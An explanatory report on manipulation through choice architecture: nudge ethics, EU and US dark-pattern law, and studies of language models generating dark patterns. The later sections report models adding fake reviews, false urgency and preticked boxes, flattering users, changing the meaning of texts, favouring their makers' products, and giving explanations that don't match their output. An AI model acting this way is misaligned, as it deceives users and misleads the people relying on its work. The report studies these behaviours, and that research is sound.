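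Hausman and Welch accept shaping people's choices when it is unavoidable, and they approve of cooling-off periods and required choice, which help people decide without pushing them either way. But they hold that deliberately shaping choices imposes one person's will on another, even if people would have chosen just as badly without it. Gingerich (2015) quotes a stronger passage, in which they say that attempts to undermine someone's control over her own deliberation are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion.

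Sunstein replies that nudges leave agency intact because people remain free to choose. That doesn't really answer the objection, since Hausman and Welch already grant that nudges leave freedom of choice almost untouched. Susser and colleagues also see the loss of autonomy as the main harm. In response, *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence that it does.

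None of these philosophers discusses exactly the four cases above, but their accounts suggest the following answers.

| Case | Is the influence hidden? | Does it corrupt reasoning? | Does it interfere with autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad default, no sign | Only if pupils could not easily guess the purpose | No for Noggle, perhaps for Sunstein | Somewhat |
| Salad default with a sign | No | Probably not | Less, though the default still pushes |
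| "Reject all" on the second page | For visitors who don't realise they can refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Weekend plan left out | Yes, if the publisher meant to hide it | Yes, if readers come to believe they have seen every plan | Yes |

The accounts disagree most about the salad. Hausman and Welch might prefer the cafeteria to ask each pupil, "Salad or chips?" This removes the default, but the order of the options still has some influence, because people who hear a list tend to favour the last item. The first premise of the inevitability argument is therefore hard to deny in practice.

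All three accounts also rely on intention in some way. If a clerk forgets to put the weekend plan on the website, readers lose just as much, but nobody has manipulated them.

### Levy's argument that nudges give reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that well-designed nudges give people reasons. He rejects the assumption that nudges bypass people's reasoning, which critics and defenders of nudges have often shared while arguing over whether the bypassing matters.

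One of Levy's examples is an experiment in which 54 percent of lung specialists ordered a CT scan for an imaginary patient. When the case notes said that another doctor had already ordered the scan, 71 percent let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs, so it is rational to give it some weight. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre similarly argues that an option is usually the default because most people find it good enough or because experts chose it.

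This is a good defence of the person who keeps a default, but not necessarily of the person who set it. Levy accepts that designers can undermine autonomy by giving people bad reasons, and notes that lies don't bypass reasoning either. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, also thinks that a nudged person can reason well, but sees a danger in this because designers can count on people's sensible habits to lead them to the designers' own ends.

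Levy's argument also fits some forms of influence better than others. Moving "Reject all" to the second page gives nobody a reason to accept cookies. Some visitors miss the button and others can't be bothered to look for it. The top place on a ballot isn't advice either when officials have drawn the order by lot. Levy answers that voters are trusting whoever made the list, a habit that normally works but fails here.

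### Whether a default amounts to a statement

If people read a default as advice, as experiments suggest they often do, a default set against their interests can mislead them without a false sentence. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how this happens in conversation. Listeners expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires, and they work out what the speaker must mean if those expectations hold. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. Both statements may be true, but the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because otherwise the teacher would have praised the student's philosophical ability. Grice called this kind of unstated message an implicature.

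A subscriber could reason in much the same way about the newspaper's ticked renewal box. The publisher had to leave the box either ticked or empty, and it knows what subscribers usually want. If it is trying to be helpful, it presumably ticked the box because most people want to renew. She could then conclude that renewing probably suits her too. If the publisher actually ticked the box because many people forget to cancel, she has reached a false conclusion even though every word on the screen is true.

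Grice held that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding words that don't contradict the original ones. The advice implied by the ticked box can be cancelled this way. If the publisher added, "We tick this box because renewals earn us money," the label would still be accurate, but few people would take the tick as advice. Leaving out the weekend plan also sends a message, though a weaker one. Readers who see three plans under "Choose your plan" may well assume that there isn't a much cheaper one, and a note about other plans would cancel that message.

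The comparison with speech is imperfect because Grice's speakers want their audience to recognise what they mean, while the publisher would probably prefer that nobody think about the tick at all. The subscriber may be more like a driver who sees a full car park and decides that the restaurant must be good, though nobody has told her so.

Implicature also depends on the audience expecting cooperation, and most people know that a newspaper wants their money. A self-serving default is therefore more misleading when it comes from someone people have good reason to trust, such as a doctor, or an employer choosing a pension fund for its staff.

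A rule against misleading implicatures would go further than a ban on false claims, and might well cover the ticked box. It would not cover the second-page "Reject all" button, which gives no advice, but it might cover tracking visitors who close the banner. Many people in the study by Farronato and colleagues took closing a banner to mean refusing, which is a natural way to understand an X in the corner. A site operator who knows this and tracks those visitors anyway is relying on a false belief that the site's button encouraged.

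### The publicity test

The publicity test does not require a definition of manipulation. A design passes if it would still work after the designer explained it to the people it affects, and if the designer could defend it to them. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow a version from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. They combine it with two conditions, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, that an influence must meet to avoid being manipulative at all.

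Leaving out the weekend plan does badly on both parts of the test. A full explanation would have to mention the plan, and readers who wanted it could then buy it by phone. The publisher would also struggle to defend the omission to readers who had paid three times as much for a month's access.

The cookie banner shows that a design can be manipulative even if it would still work once people knew its purpose. Suppose the newspaper announced, "We put 'Reject all' on the next page so that fewer of you would use it." Some visitors would then know where to look, but others still wouldn't bother with the extra click. Friction and nagging can work despite a full explanation because they don't depend on ignorance. De Marco and Douglas (2023) conclude that the link between a nudge's transparency and how easily people can resist it is weak at best. The banner counts as manipulation because the newspaper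 couldn't defend that announcement to its visitors.

A design that stops working once people understand it isn't always clearly wrong. In another example from Ivanković and Moles, Carolyn wants to promote a vegan dish to customers who mostly eat meat. She puts it in the second most prominent spot because, in the most prominent one, customers might notice that she was steering them and choose something else out of defiance. If she explained this to them, the plan would probably fail. She might still be able to defend promoting the dish, but not everyone would accept her method.

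Real explanations are also less effective than the imaginary ones in the test. Ivanković and Moles describe Jeff, a high school student who reads the cafeteria's posters about how layouts influence people and takes the advice seriously for a while. As his exams get closer, he stops noticing the posters, and the layout influences him as before. Pupils would probably stop noticing the sign above the salad too. The sign would still be useful to parents or journalists who wanted to challenge the policy, but the cafeteria couldn't assume that every pupil who took the salad had thought about it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people choose differently after an explanation.

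Designers can easily pass the test if they only imagine how people would react, since most can think of a flattering explanation for their own work. The test is harder to pass if they have to publish that explanation. If the newspaper says it ticks the renewal box because most subscribers want to renew, it could ask new subscribers whether they want to renew on a screen with no default, then show the result next to the box.

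## What EU and US law forbids

A company can break EU or US law with a screen on which every sentence is true, and regulators often don't have to prove that it meant to mislead anyone. Apart from the French cookie fines, few large cases have been solely about steering people without false statements, so it is often hard to tell what a court would allow. The laws mainly protect consumers and users of online platforms, and seldom protect people at work.

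### EU consumer law today

The main EU law on how companies treat their customers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans misleading practices. Even accurate information counts as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Leaving out information that the average consumer needs can also be misleading.

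The directive also bans aggressive practices, meaning harassment, coercion and undue influence. One factor in judging whether a practice is aggressive is whether the company has put up onerous or disproportionate barriers to ending a contract, so authorities already have a basis for cases against companies that make it hard to cancel.

The directive ends with a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time, which fits the fake countdown timers in the 2019 crawl. If a practice isn't on the list, a regulator has to show that it is likely to change what the average consumer decides.

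*Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists other laws that already apply to dark patterns, including the GDPR, which sets conditions for consent. The Consumer Rights Directive entitles customers to a refund of any extra payment they did not expressly agree to, including a charge added by a preticked box.

These rules might not cover the imaginary newspaper's designs. Its renewal box might not count as adding an "extra" payment, since a renewal arguably just continues the main contract. Leaving out the weekend plan isn't clearly a misleading omission, because the duty to inform is mainly about the product on offer, and shops don't usually have to mention that they sell something cheaper. A regulator could bring a case over either design, but would have to rely on the directive's general rules.

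### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to the law's preamble, a dark pattern can do this "either on purpose or in effect", so a platform can't defend itself just by showing that the effect was unintended.

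Article 25 lists three practices on which the European Commission, the EU's executive, may issue guidelines:

- giving some choices more prominence than others when asking users for a decision
- asking users again for a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups that get in their way
- making it harder to end a service than to sign up for it

None of these needs a false claim. But using a design on the list isn't automatically illegal. The Commission would still have to show that a platform's design, such as a bright "accept" button beside a pale "reject" button, impairs users' decisions. That could be difficult for colour alone, because greying out a button made little difference in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues.

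Article 25 applies only to online platforms, services that store what users post and make it public, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores. A newspaper that sells its own subscriptions is not one. The preamble gives the comments section of an online newspaper as an example of a feature too minor to make a website a platform. Small firms are also mostly exempt.

The article also doesn't apply to practices "covered by" the 2005 directive or the GDPR. If "covered" means everything within the scope of those laws, the exclusion takes in nearly all selling to consumers and nearly all requests for personal data. Article 25 would then apply mainly to matters such as how users report a post or complain about a decision. If "covered" means only the practices that those laws forbid, Article 25 can still apply to a marketplace's checkout page. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes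 the resulting gap in the DSA as deliberate.

### The cases against X and Meta

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Two of the three breaches concerned X's public archive of adverts and researchers' access to its data, not choice architecture.

The design breach concerned the blue tick next to users' names. Twitter, as X was then called, originally gave the tick to prominent accounts after checking who ran them. X later let anyone buy it without meaningful checks, but still called these accounts "verified". The Commission explained that the DSA doesn't oblige platforms to verify their users, but does forbid them to claim falsely that they have. The decision confirms that a small badge can be a deceptive design. It is poor evidence of how Article 25 applies to defaults, the order of options or friction,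 because a ban on false claims would probably have covered the badge too. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

The case against Meta was closer to truthful steering. In preliminary findings of October 2025, the Commission said that the screens for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram appeared to impose unnecessary steps and extra demands on users, and to use dark patterns that could confuse or discourage them. An extra step can discourage a report even if every instruction on the screen is correct. The Commission also said that users who appealed against Meta's moderation decisions seemed unable to explain their side or provide evidence.

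On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's promises to change these systems and made them legally binding. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Accepting commitments under the DSA ends a case without a finding that the company broke the law, although the Commission can reopen it if the company breaks them. The outcome may help users, but it doesn't establish how many steps are too many. The DSA separately requires platforms to make reporting and complaints easy, so the case never depended on Article 25 alone.

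### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would cover far more companies than Article 25 does. The Act would repeal the 2005 directive and move its content into a regulation, which would apply directly throughout the EU and replace the 27 national versions. The European Parliament and the Council can still change the proposal. A separate accompanying proposal covers cookies.

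Article 10 of the draft would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to Article 25 of the DSA, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. The imaginary newspaper would therefore have to comply.

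The draft also adds a section on digital design to the blacklist in Annex I. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported two days before publication that the section would list ten designs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, names false low-stock claims, preticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, adds fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. Of these designs, only the stock claims and the notifications have to be false, while the rest can steer people with accurate wording.

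A blacklist makes cases simpler, because a regulator only has to show that a screen matches a description on the list. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights group EDRi, thinks this is its main benefit. She argues that existing law often forbids the same designs, but regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the designs have spread anyway.

Designers can get around a list by switching to something just outside it. To address this, the draft would let the Commission add or modify entries through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts itself under powers in the main law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 29 would also ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness.

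Lawyers disagree about the delegated acts. A post on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether the Commission may use them to extend outright bans, since the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council. Sibony and colleagues want to widen the power so that the Commission could update the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops, which the draft covers despite its title.

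The blacklisted designs in these reports don't include plan order or decoys. A regulator who objected to the newspaper's $118 plan would probably have to use the general ban and show that the plan was likely to materially distort what readers buy. The experiments on decoys would give the newspaper a good defence. A case against its ticked renewal box would have much stronger evidence.

The Commission could itself investigate a company for infringements that are widespread across the EU and fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would need the power to fine companies at least 4 percent of their turnover in the countries concerned. In its impact assessment, cited by Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer harm, including the value of lost time.

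The new law would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which gives companies little time to redesign their websites. But negotiations have to finish first, and *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments, cites a timeline in which the law would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

### Objections to the proposal

Article 17 would require companies to let people switch off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily use. Much of the criticism is about these features being on by default.

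According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered keeping addictive design features off unless users opted in, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported action on addictive design, 58 percent wanted an opt-in requirement.

*Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, defended the choice. She said many adults like such features, for example in apps for exercise or learning languages, and promised that the switch would be "very visible". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, fears that the switch will become another stupid cookie banner, and pointed out that technology companies had asked for an opt-out.

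People who want these features, as Virkkunen rightly says some do, could turn them on just as easily as others could turn them off. If users behave like most people in experiments on defaults, many will keep the setting they start with, especially if they have no strong view. The starting setting would then affect more people than the visibility of the switch would.

Under the subscription rules, a free trial would become a paid contract only if the customer confirmed it at the end. Companies would also have to send reminders before renewals and allow online cancellation in a few clicks. In *Digitalregeln*, the law professor Christoph Busch welcomes these rules but notes that the one on trials covers only free trials. A company could charge a symbolic €1 for the first month and let the contract continue by default. The newspaper could also keep renewing its yearly plan automatically, as long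 as it sent the reminder and didn't use a banned design to get the customer's agreement.

It isn't clear how the proposal would interact with the DSA. The DSA exempts practices covered by the 2005 directive, and references to that directive would become references to the new law. But according to Busch and colleagues, the DSA would take precedence over the new law where the two overlap. Unless this is clarified, a marketplace accused of a manipulative checkout page could argue under each law that the other applies. Domínguez de Olazábal also wants the text to make clear that a company can't excuse a manipulative feature by letting users turn it off.

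Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, calls the general ban on manipulative design ambitious but says everything will depend on enforcement. The title calls the law a slacker, mainly because it leaves other practices legal, such as most personalised advertising and charging higher prices to adults who look wealthy.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a rule on manipulation that applies whether or not anyone is buying something. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, when all of the following are true:

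- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.
- They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. According to the law's preamble, the provider doesn't have to intend the harm. But the system must use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, and it is uncertain whether an ordinary default or a self-serving ordering of options would count. The requirement of significant harm also rules out most consumer law cases. Few people would say that an unwanted newspaper subscription causes significant harm, for example.

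Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These duties could support an objection to a screen that hides the button to reject a recommendation, but they don't specify which options a system must show or in what order. An overseer who can override a shortlist of three candidates may still never learn about a fourth. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since warnings about missing causes had little effect in the fault-tree experiment.

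Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council have since agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as toys.

### Deception and unfairness in US law

The United States has no general federal law on dark patterns. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, relies largely on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice can violate section 5 by being unfair even if it is not deceptive.

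Since 1983, the FTC has considered a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The agency considers the overall impression, so a screen can be deceptive even if it includes accurate small print, such as the small grey price in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment.

Since 1994 the FTC Act itself has defined unfairness. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

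1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

This definition does not require a statement, so it can cover a screen that contains no misleading words. The injury can also be substantial if many people each lose a small amount.

In 2022, the FTC accused Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, of unfairly charging players for purchases they had not agreed to. According to the complaint, confusing and inconsistent button layouts let players buy items with a single press. Some were charged while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, and others while trying to preview an item. Epic settled for $245 million, to be used for refunds, so no court decided whether the layout itself broke the law.

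The hardest question is often whether people could reasonably avoid the harm. The newspaper could argue that a subscriber only has to untick a box. The FTC could cite experiments showing how many more people accept when a box starts ticked, but these would establish only that the design changes choices. The FTC would also need to show why a reasonable person might miss or misunderstand the box. The newspaper could add that automatic renewal benefits readers who don't want their access to stop. A case against the order of the three plans would be even harder to make, because it is difficult to identify any injury to a reader who got the plan she chose at the stated price.

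### Subscriptions and the Amazon settlement

Congress passed a more specific law on subscriptions in 2010, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). It covers negative options, which are offers where the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. An online seller that uses one must clearly disclose all the important terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

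The newspaper's renewal box is easier to challenge under ROSCA than under section 5. Even if its label is accurate, a tick that the publisher put there is weak evidence that the subscriber gave express consent. ROSCA also lets the FTC seek civil penalties, which it generally can't do for a first breach of section 5.

In the largest ROSCA case, the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. The complaint described a cancellation process with four pages, six clicks and 15 options, which Amazon staff had named "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge had already ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms.

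The FTC announced a total of $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. Amazon also has to change its screens:

- Customers must get a clear and conspicuous button to decline Prime, which can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping".
- The sign-up process must clearly show the price, the dates and frequency of charges, whether the membership renews automatically, and how to cancel.
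- Cancelling must be easy, cheap and quick, and must be possible by the same method that the customer used to sign up.

The settlement's ban on the old button is a rare order against confirmshaming, and its cancellation rule targets friction. But the settlement binds only Amazon. An independent supervisor will monitor the refunds, while the FTC has to check whether the new screens are good enough.

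A company can breach ROSCA without intending to, but civil penalties depend on whether it knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful. Amazon's internal messages were therefore important, including one in which an employee called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world". A firm that chose its screens through automated A/B tests might leave fewer such messages, though the test results could show that it knew what effect the screens had.

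The FTC had tried to set a similar standard for all sellers with its "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024, which would have required them to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule on 8 July 2025, days before its main parts were due to apply. The court objected that the FTC had not published the preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives required for rules expected to have an annual economic effect of more than $100 million. It did not decide whether the FTC could require easy cancellation. The agency reopened the subject in March 2026, but until it adopts a new rule, it has to rely on ROSCA's less precise requirement that sellers provide a "simple" way to cancel.

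### Rules in California and New York City

California has one of the most precise rules on asymmetric presentation. Regulations under its consumer privacy law require symmetry in choice, which means the path to a more private option can't be longer, harder or slower than the path to a less private one. A banner with "Accept all" and "Decline all" meets this requirement, but one that offers only "Accept all" and "Preferences" doesn't. Making the "yes" button larger or more eye-catching than the "no" button also violates the rule.

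A regulator can check much of this by counting clicks, without estimating how users would have behaved with a different design. In March 2025 California's privacy agency fined American Honda $632,500, partly because its cookie tool required two steps to refuse tracking but only one to allow it.

The regulations also define a dark pattern more broadly, as an interface that substantially impairs people's choices. The designer's intent is relevant but not decisive, and agreement that a company obtains through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. The symmetry rule protects only privacy choices. It would apply to the newspaper's cookie banner if the publisher were large enough for the privacy law to cover it, but not to the order of the paper's subscription plans.

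In January 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, signed orders telling the city's consumer protection agency to act against hidden fees and subscription traps. A city rule that took effect in February requires hotels to include mandatory fees in the prices they advertise. Hotels therefore can't wait to show the full price until customers have spent time on a booking, even if the price they eventually show is correct.

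### Effects, intentions and listed designs

Most of these laws judge a design by its likely effect, as this comparison shows.

| Law | Who must comply | What a regulator has to show | Role of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms | The design deceives, manipulates or otherwise impairs free and informed decisions | Not required |
| EU directive of 2005 | Traders selling to consumers | The practice is on the blacklist, or is likely to distort consumers' decisions | Generally not required |
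| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Traders with an online interface | The design is on the blacklist, or is likely to deceive, manipulate or distort | Generally not required |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and users of AI systems | A banned technique changes a decision, with significant harm likely | Intent to harm not required, but "purposefully" is open to argument |
| FTC Act, deception | Most businesses | Reasonable consumers are likely to be misled about something important | Not required |
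| FTC Act, unfairness | Most businesses | Substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and benefits don't outweigh | Not required |
| ROSCA | Online sellers using negative options | Disclosure, consent or simple cancellation is missing | Knowledge matters for penalties |
| California's symmetry rule | Businesses under its privacy law | The more private choice is harder to make | Relevant, not decisive |

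An effect test can catch a new, unlisted design, but the regulator needs evidence of how people would have chosen without it. Companies usually have the best evidence, because they can compare versions of a page on real customers. Use of a listed design is easier to prove, but companies can also more easily avoid the listed design while complying only with the wording of the rule. A symmetry rule works well for two options such as "accept" and "reject" but is of little use for a list of ten hotels, because one of them has to come first.

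The laws also differ in whom they protect. EU consumer law covers people acting outside their trade or profession, as would the proposed act. The DSA protects anyone who uses a platform, including businesses. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers when a seller cheated them.

Suppose a purchasing manager uses her company's AI agent, which proposes three suppliers and asks her to approve one. She isn't a consumer, and the approval screen isn't an online platform. Choosing suppliers is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not normally apply. Article 5 could protect her only if the agent used a banned technique and significant harm was likely. If the agent merely put a poor supplier first and left out a better one, her employer might have a complaint against the agent's vendor, probably under their contract.

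The proposed Digital Fairness Act contains rules on AI agents that shop for people. Busch considers these rules especially important because they are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. They would help the manager when she sends an agent to buy her own shoes, but not when she approves an order for her employer.

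## Language models that produce dark patterns

Language models now write a large and growing share of the code for web pages, according to *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the imaginary newspaper asked a model to build its subscription page, the page could contain dark patterns that nobody at the newspaper had requested. The laws on dark patterns mostly judge a design by its likely effect, so the newspaper probably couldn't defend itself by blaming the model. Models can also steer people in conversation, but much of what researchers call dark patterns in that setting is flattery or false friendship rather than choice architecture.

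### Pages for an imaginary shoe shop

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to build web pages for a fictitious shoe shop with the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4o. Half made a product catalogue, and half made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each person made three versions, the first of which only had to work. The second and third were meant to sell more of the shop's own shoe if the page was a catalogue, or bring in more subscribers if it was a checkout page.

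The researchers wanted the model to make the design decisions, so they kept only participants whose prompts were neutral. A neutral prompt could not name design elements such as buttons, ask for changes such as enlarging something, or use words such as "force". For example, the prompt "We need to get more people to buy our product" was acceptable.

Of the 20 first versions, 14 had no dark patterns. All of the third versions had at least one, and the average was five. The prompts were neutral about design, but they required each new version to improve sales or sign-ups.

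ChatGPT often explained what its additions were for, and in one reply mentioned "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". It warned about a possible bad effect on customers only once, when it suggested pre-ticking the newsletter box and said this needed careful handling. Seventeen participants were satisfied with their pages. When the researchers asked directly about morality, only four participants raised objections, for example to the fake reviews.

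Krauß and colleagues also gave five participants' prompts to two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final pages had two to six dark patterns and Gemini 1.5 Flash's had up to two, compared with one to nine in the ChatGPT originals. Gemini's count was low partly because the model sometimes proposed changes without adding them to the code.

### What happens when the prompt mentions sales

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test that varied the instructions systematically. They asked four models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) for 15 components of an online shop, such as a search panel or a form for cancelling a membership. Some prompts added nine business goals, including higher sales and fewer abandoned baskets. Others added seven rules in the user's interest, such as giving clear feedback. The rest added neither. Each model made every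 component six times under each of the three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,080.

People with a background in interaction design then labelled the results, and a dark pattern counted only if at least two of them agreed on it.

| Added instructions | Components with a dark pattern | Total dark patterns |
|---|---|---|
| User interests | 46.7% | 263 |
| None | 52.5% | 294 |
| Business interests | 68.3% | 504 |

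The business goals significantly increased the share of components with dark patterns, though none mentioned deception. The share fell slightly with the user rules, but the drop could be due to chance. The type of component mattered even more. All 72 deal banners had a dark pattern, as did 96 percent of membership sign-up forms, but only 6 percent of search panels did. Among the models, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 61 percent.

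Chen and colleagues then tried stronger instructions on two of the models and six of the components. Without added instructions, 54 percent of the generated components had a dark pattern. The rate was 49 percent when the prompt told the model to avoid deceptive designs, 46 percent when it also defined them, and 39 percent when it listed human values such as autonomy and informed consent. The differences overall were not statistically significant. The drop from 54 to 39 percent came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced dark patterns in 22 of 36 components without added instructions and in 11 of 36 with the list of values. DeepSeek-V3 produced them in 17 of 36 both with and without the list.

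### Which of these patterns contain a false claim

The two studies found rather different patterns, as these examples show. The counts from Krauß and colleagues are for the third versions only.

| Pattern | Study | Instances | False claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Krauß | 18 | If the old price is invented |
| Customer reviews and testimonials | Krauß | 11 | Yes, since the shop had no customers |
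| Limited-time messages | Krauß | 11 | If the offer doesn't end |
| Low-stock messages | Krauß | 7 | If the number is invented |
| Own product placed first | Krauß | 6 | No |
| Preticked or hidden sign-up | Krauß | 4 | No |
| Colours meant to prompt action | Chen | 226 | No |
| Missing information, such as how the shop uses personal data | Chen | 114 | No |
| Forced registration or sign-in | Chen | 109 | No |
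| Warnings about what a member will lose by cancelling | Chen | 47 | Usually not |
| No way to go back or remove an item | Chen | 31 | No |

The false claims on the shoe shop's pages were a kind of placeholder, because ChatGPT had no real reviews or prices to use. They would deceive customers only if somebody published them unchanged. ChatGPT seldom pointed this out, though one reply suggested replacing its reviews with real feedback. A careful owner would probably notice an invented customer before publishing the page, but could easily miss a preticked box or a form that nobody can close. In the most extreme model-generated membership cancellation forms that Chen and colleagues found, the only option was to pause the membership.

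The overall figure of 55.8 percent includes some weak cases. The largest group is bright colours, which the researchers counted because the models' output described them as a way to create urgency or a positive feeling. Highlighting a button has had small or undetectable effects in experiments on cookie banners. Some of the missing privacy information might also appear elsewhere on a complete page.

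Chen and colleagues asked the models to explain each design, including what would make it appear, and used the answers to decide whether a sign-up form would block a shopper's way. Such explanations may be unreliable. *Design Theater* (2026), a study of 120 interfaces from five design tools, found that the tools' stated reasons often didn't match what they had built, especially in how the interface worked. Chen and colleagues also excluded JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive, so they could have missed patterns such as working countdowns.

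They also compared their results with the 2019 crawl of shopping sites and concluded that models rely on visual steering more than human designers do. But the crawl could detect little visual steering, which may explain the difference.

Newer models have replaced all the ones in these two studies, and their rates could be quite different. Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* proposes an audit of 600 designs from tools such as Cursor and v0, using both neutral and business prompts. Tests of other behaviour suggest that an average across models is a poor guide to any one of them. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which measured deception in software tasks rather than interfaces, found rates of 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 90.8 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash on one of its two measures.

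### DarkBench and dark patterns in conversation

A chatbot's reply has no buttons to grey out, so researchers have had to decide what counts as a dark pattern in conversation. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) chose six categories for *DarkBench* and, with help from language models, wrote 660 prompts to elicit them. They tested 14 models from five companies. The last column of the table compares each category with choice architecture as defined at the start.

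| Category | What the model does | Average rate | What kind of influence it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text it is rewriting or summarising | 79% | Misrepresentation |
| User retention | Tries to build a friendship with the user | 77% | Emotional appeal |
| Harmful generation | Produces dangerous or misleading content | 55% | Usually none, since the user asked for it |
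| Anthropomorphisation | Presents itself as a person, or as something else that isn't a chatbot | 35% | Often a false claim |
| Brand bias | Favours its maker's products | 29% | Choice architecture if it ranks or omits rivals |
| Sycophancy | Is even slightly untruthful to support the user's beliefs | 13% | Flattery, with a false claim |

Of DarkBench's categories, only brand bias resembles the techniques in the earlier sections, and even that can take the form of a false claim about a rival. Sneaking could become choice architecture if a model summarized a list of options and left one out, which is a concern for AI agents that prepare choices for an overseer. But DarkBench tested sneaking with requests such as correcting the grammar of "Traditional news outlets are obsolete and irrelevant today," where softening the opinion would count as sneaking.

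Kran and colleagues collected one reply from each model to each prompt, 9,240 in all. Three language models then judged every reply. Dark patterns appeared in 48 percent of the replies. The rate ranged from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

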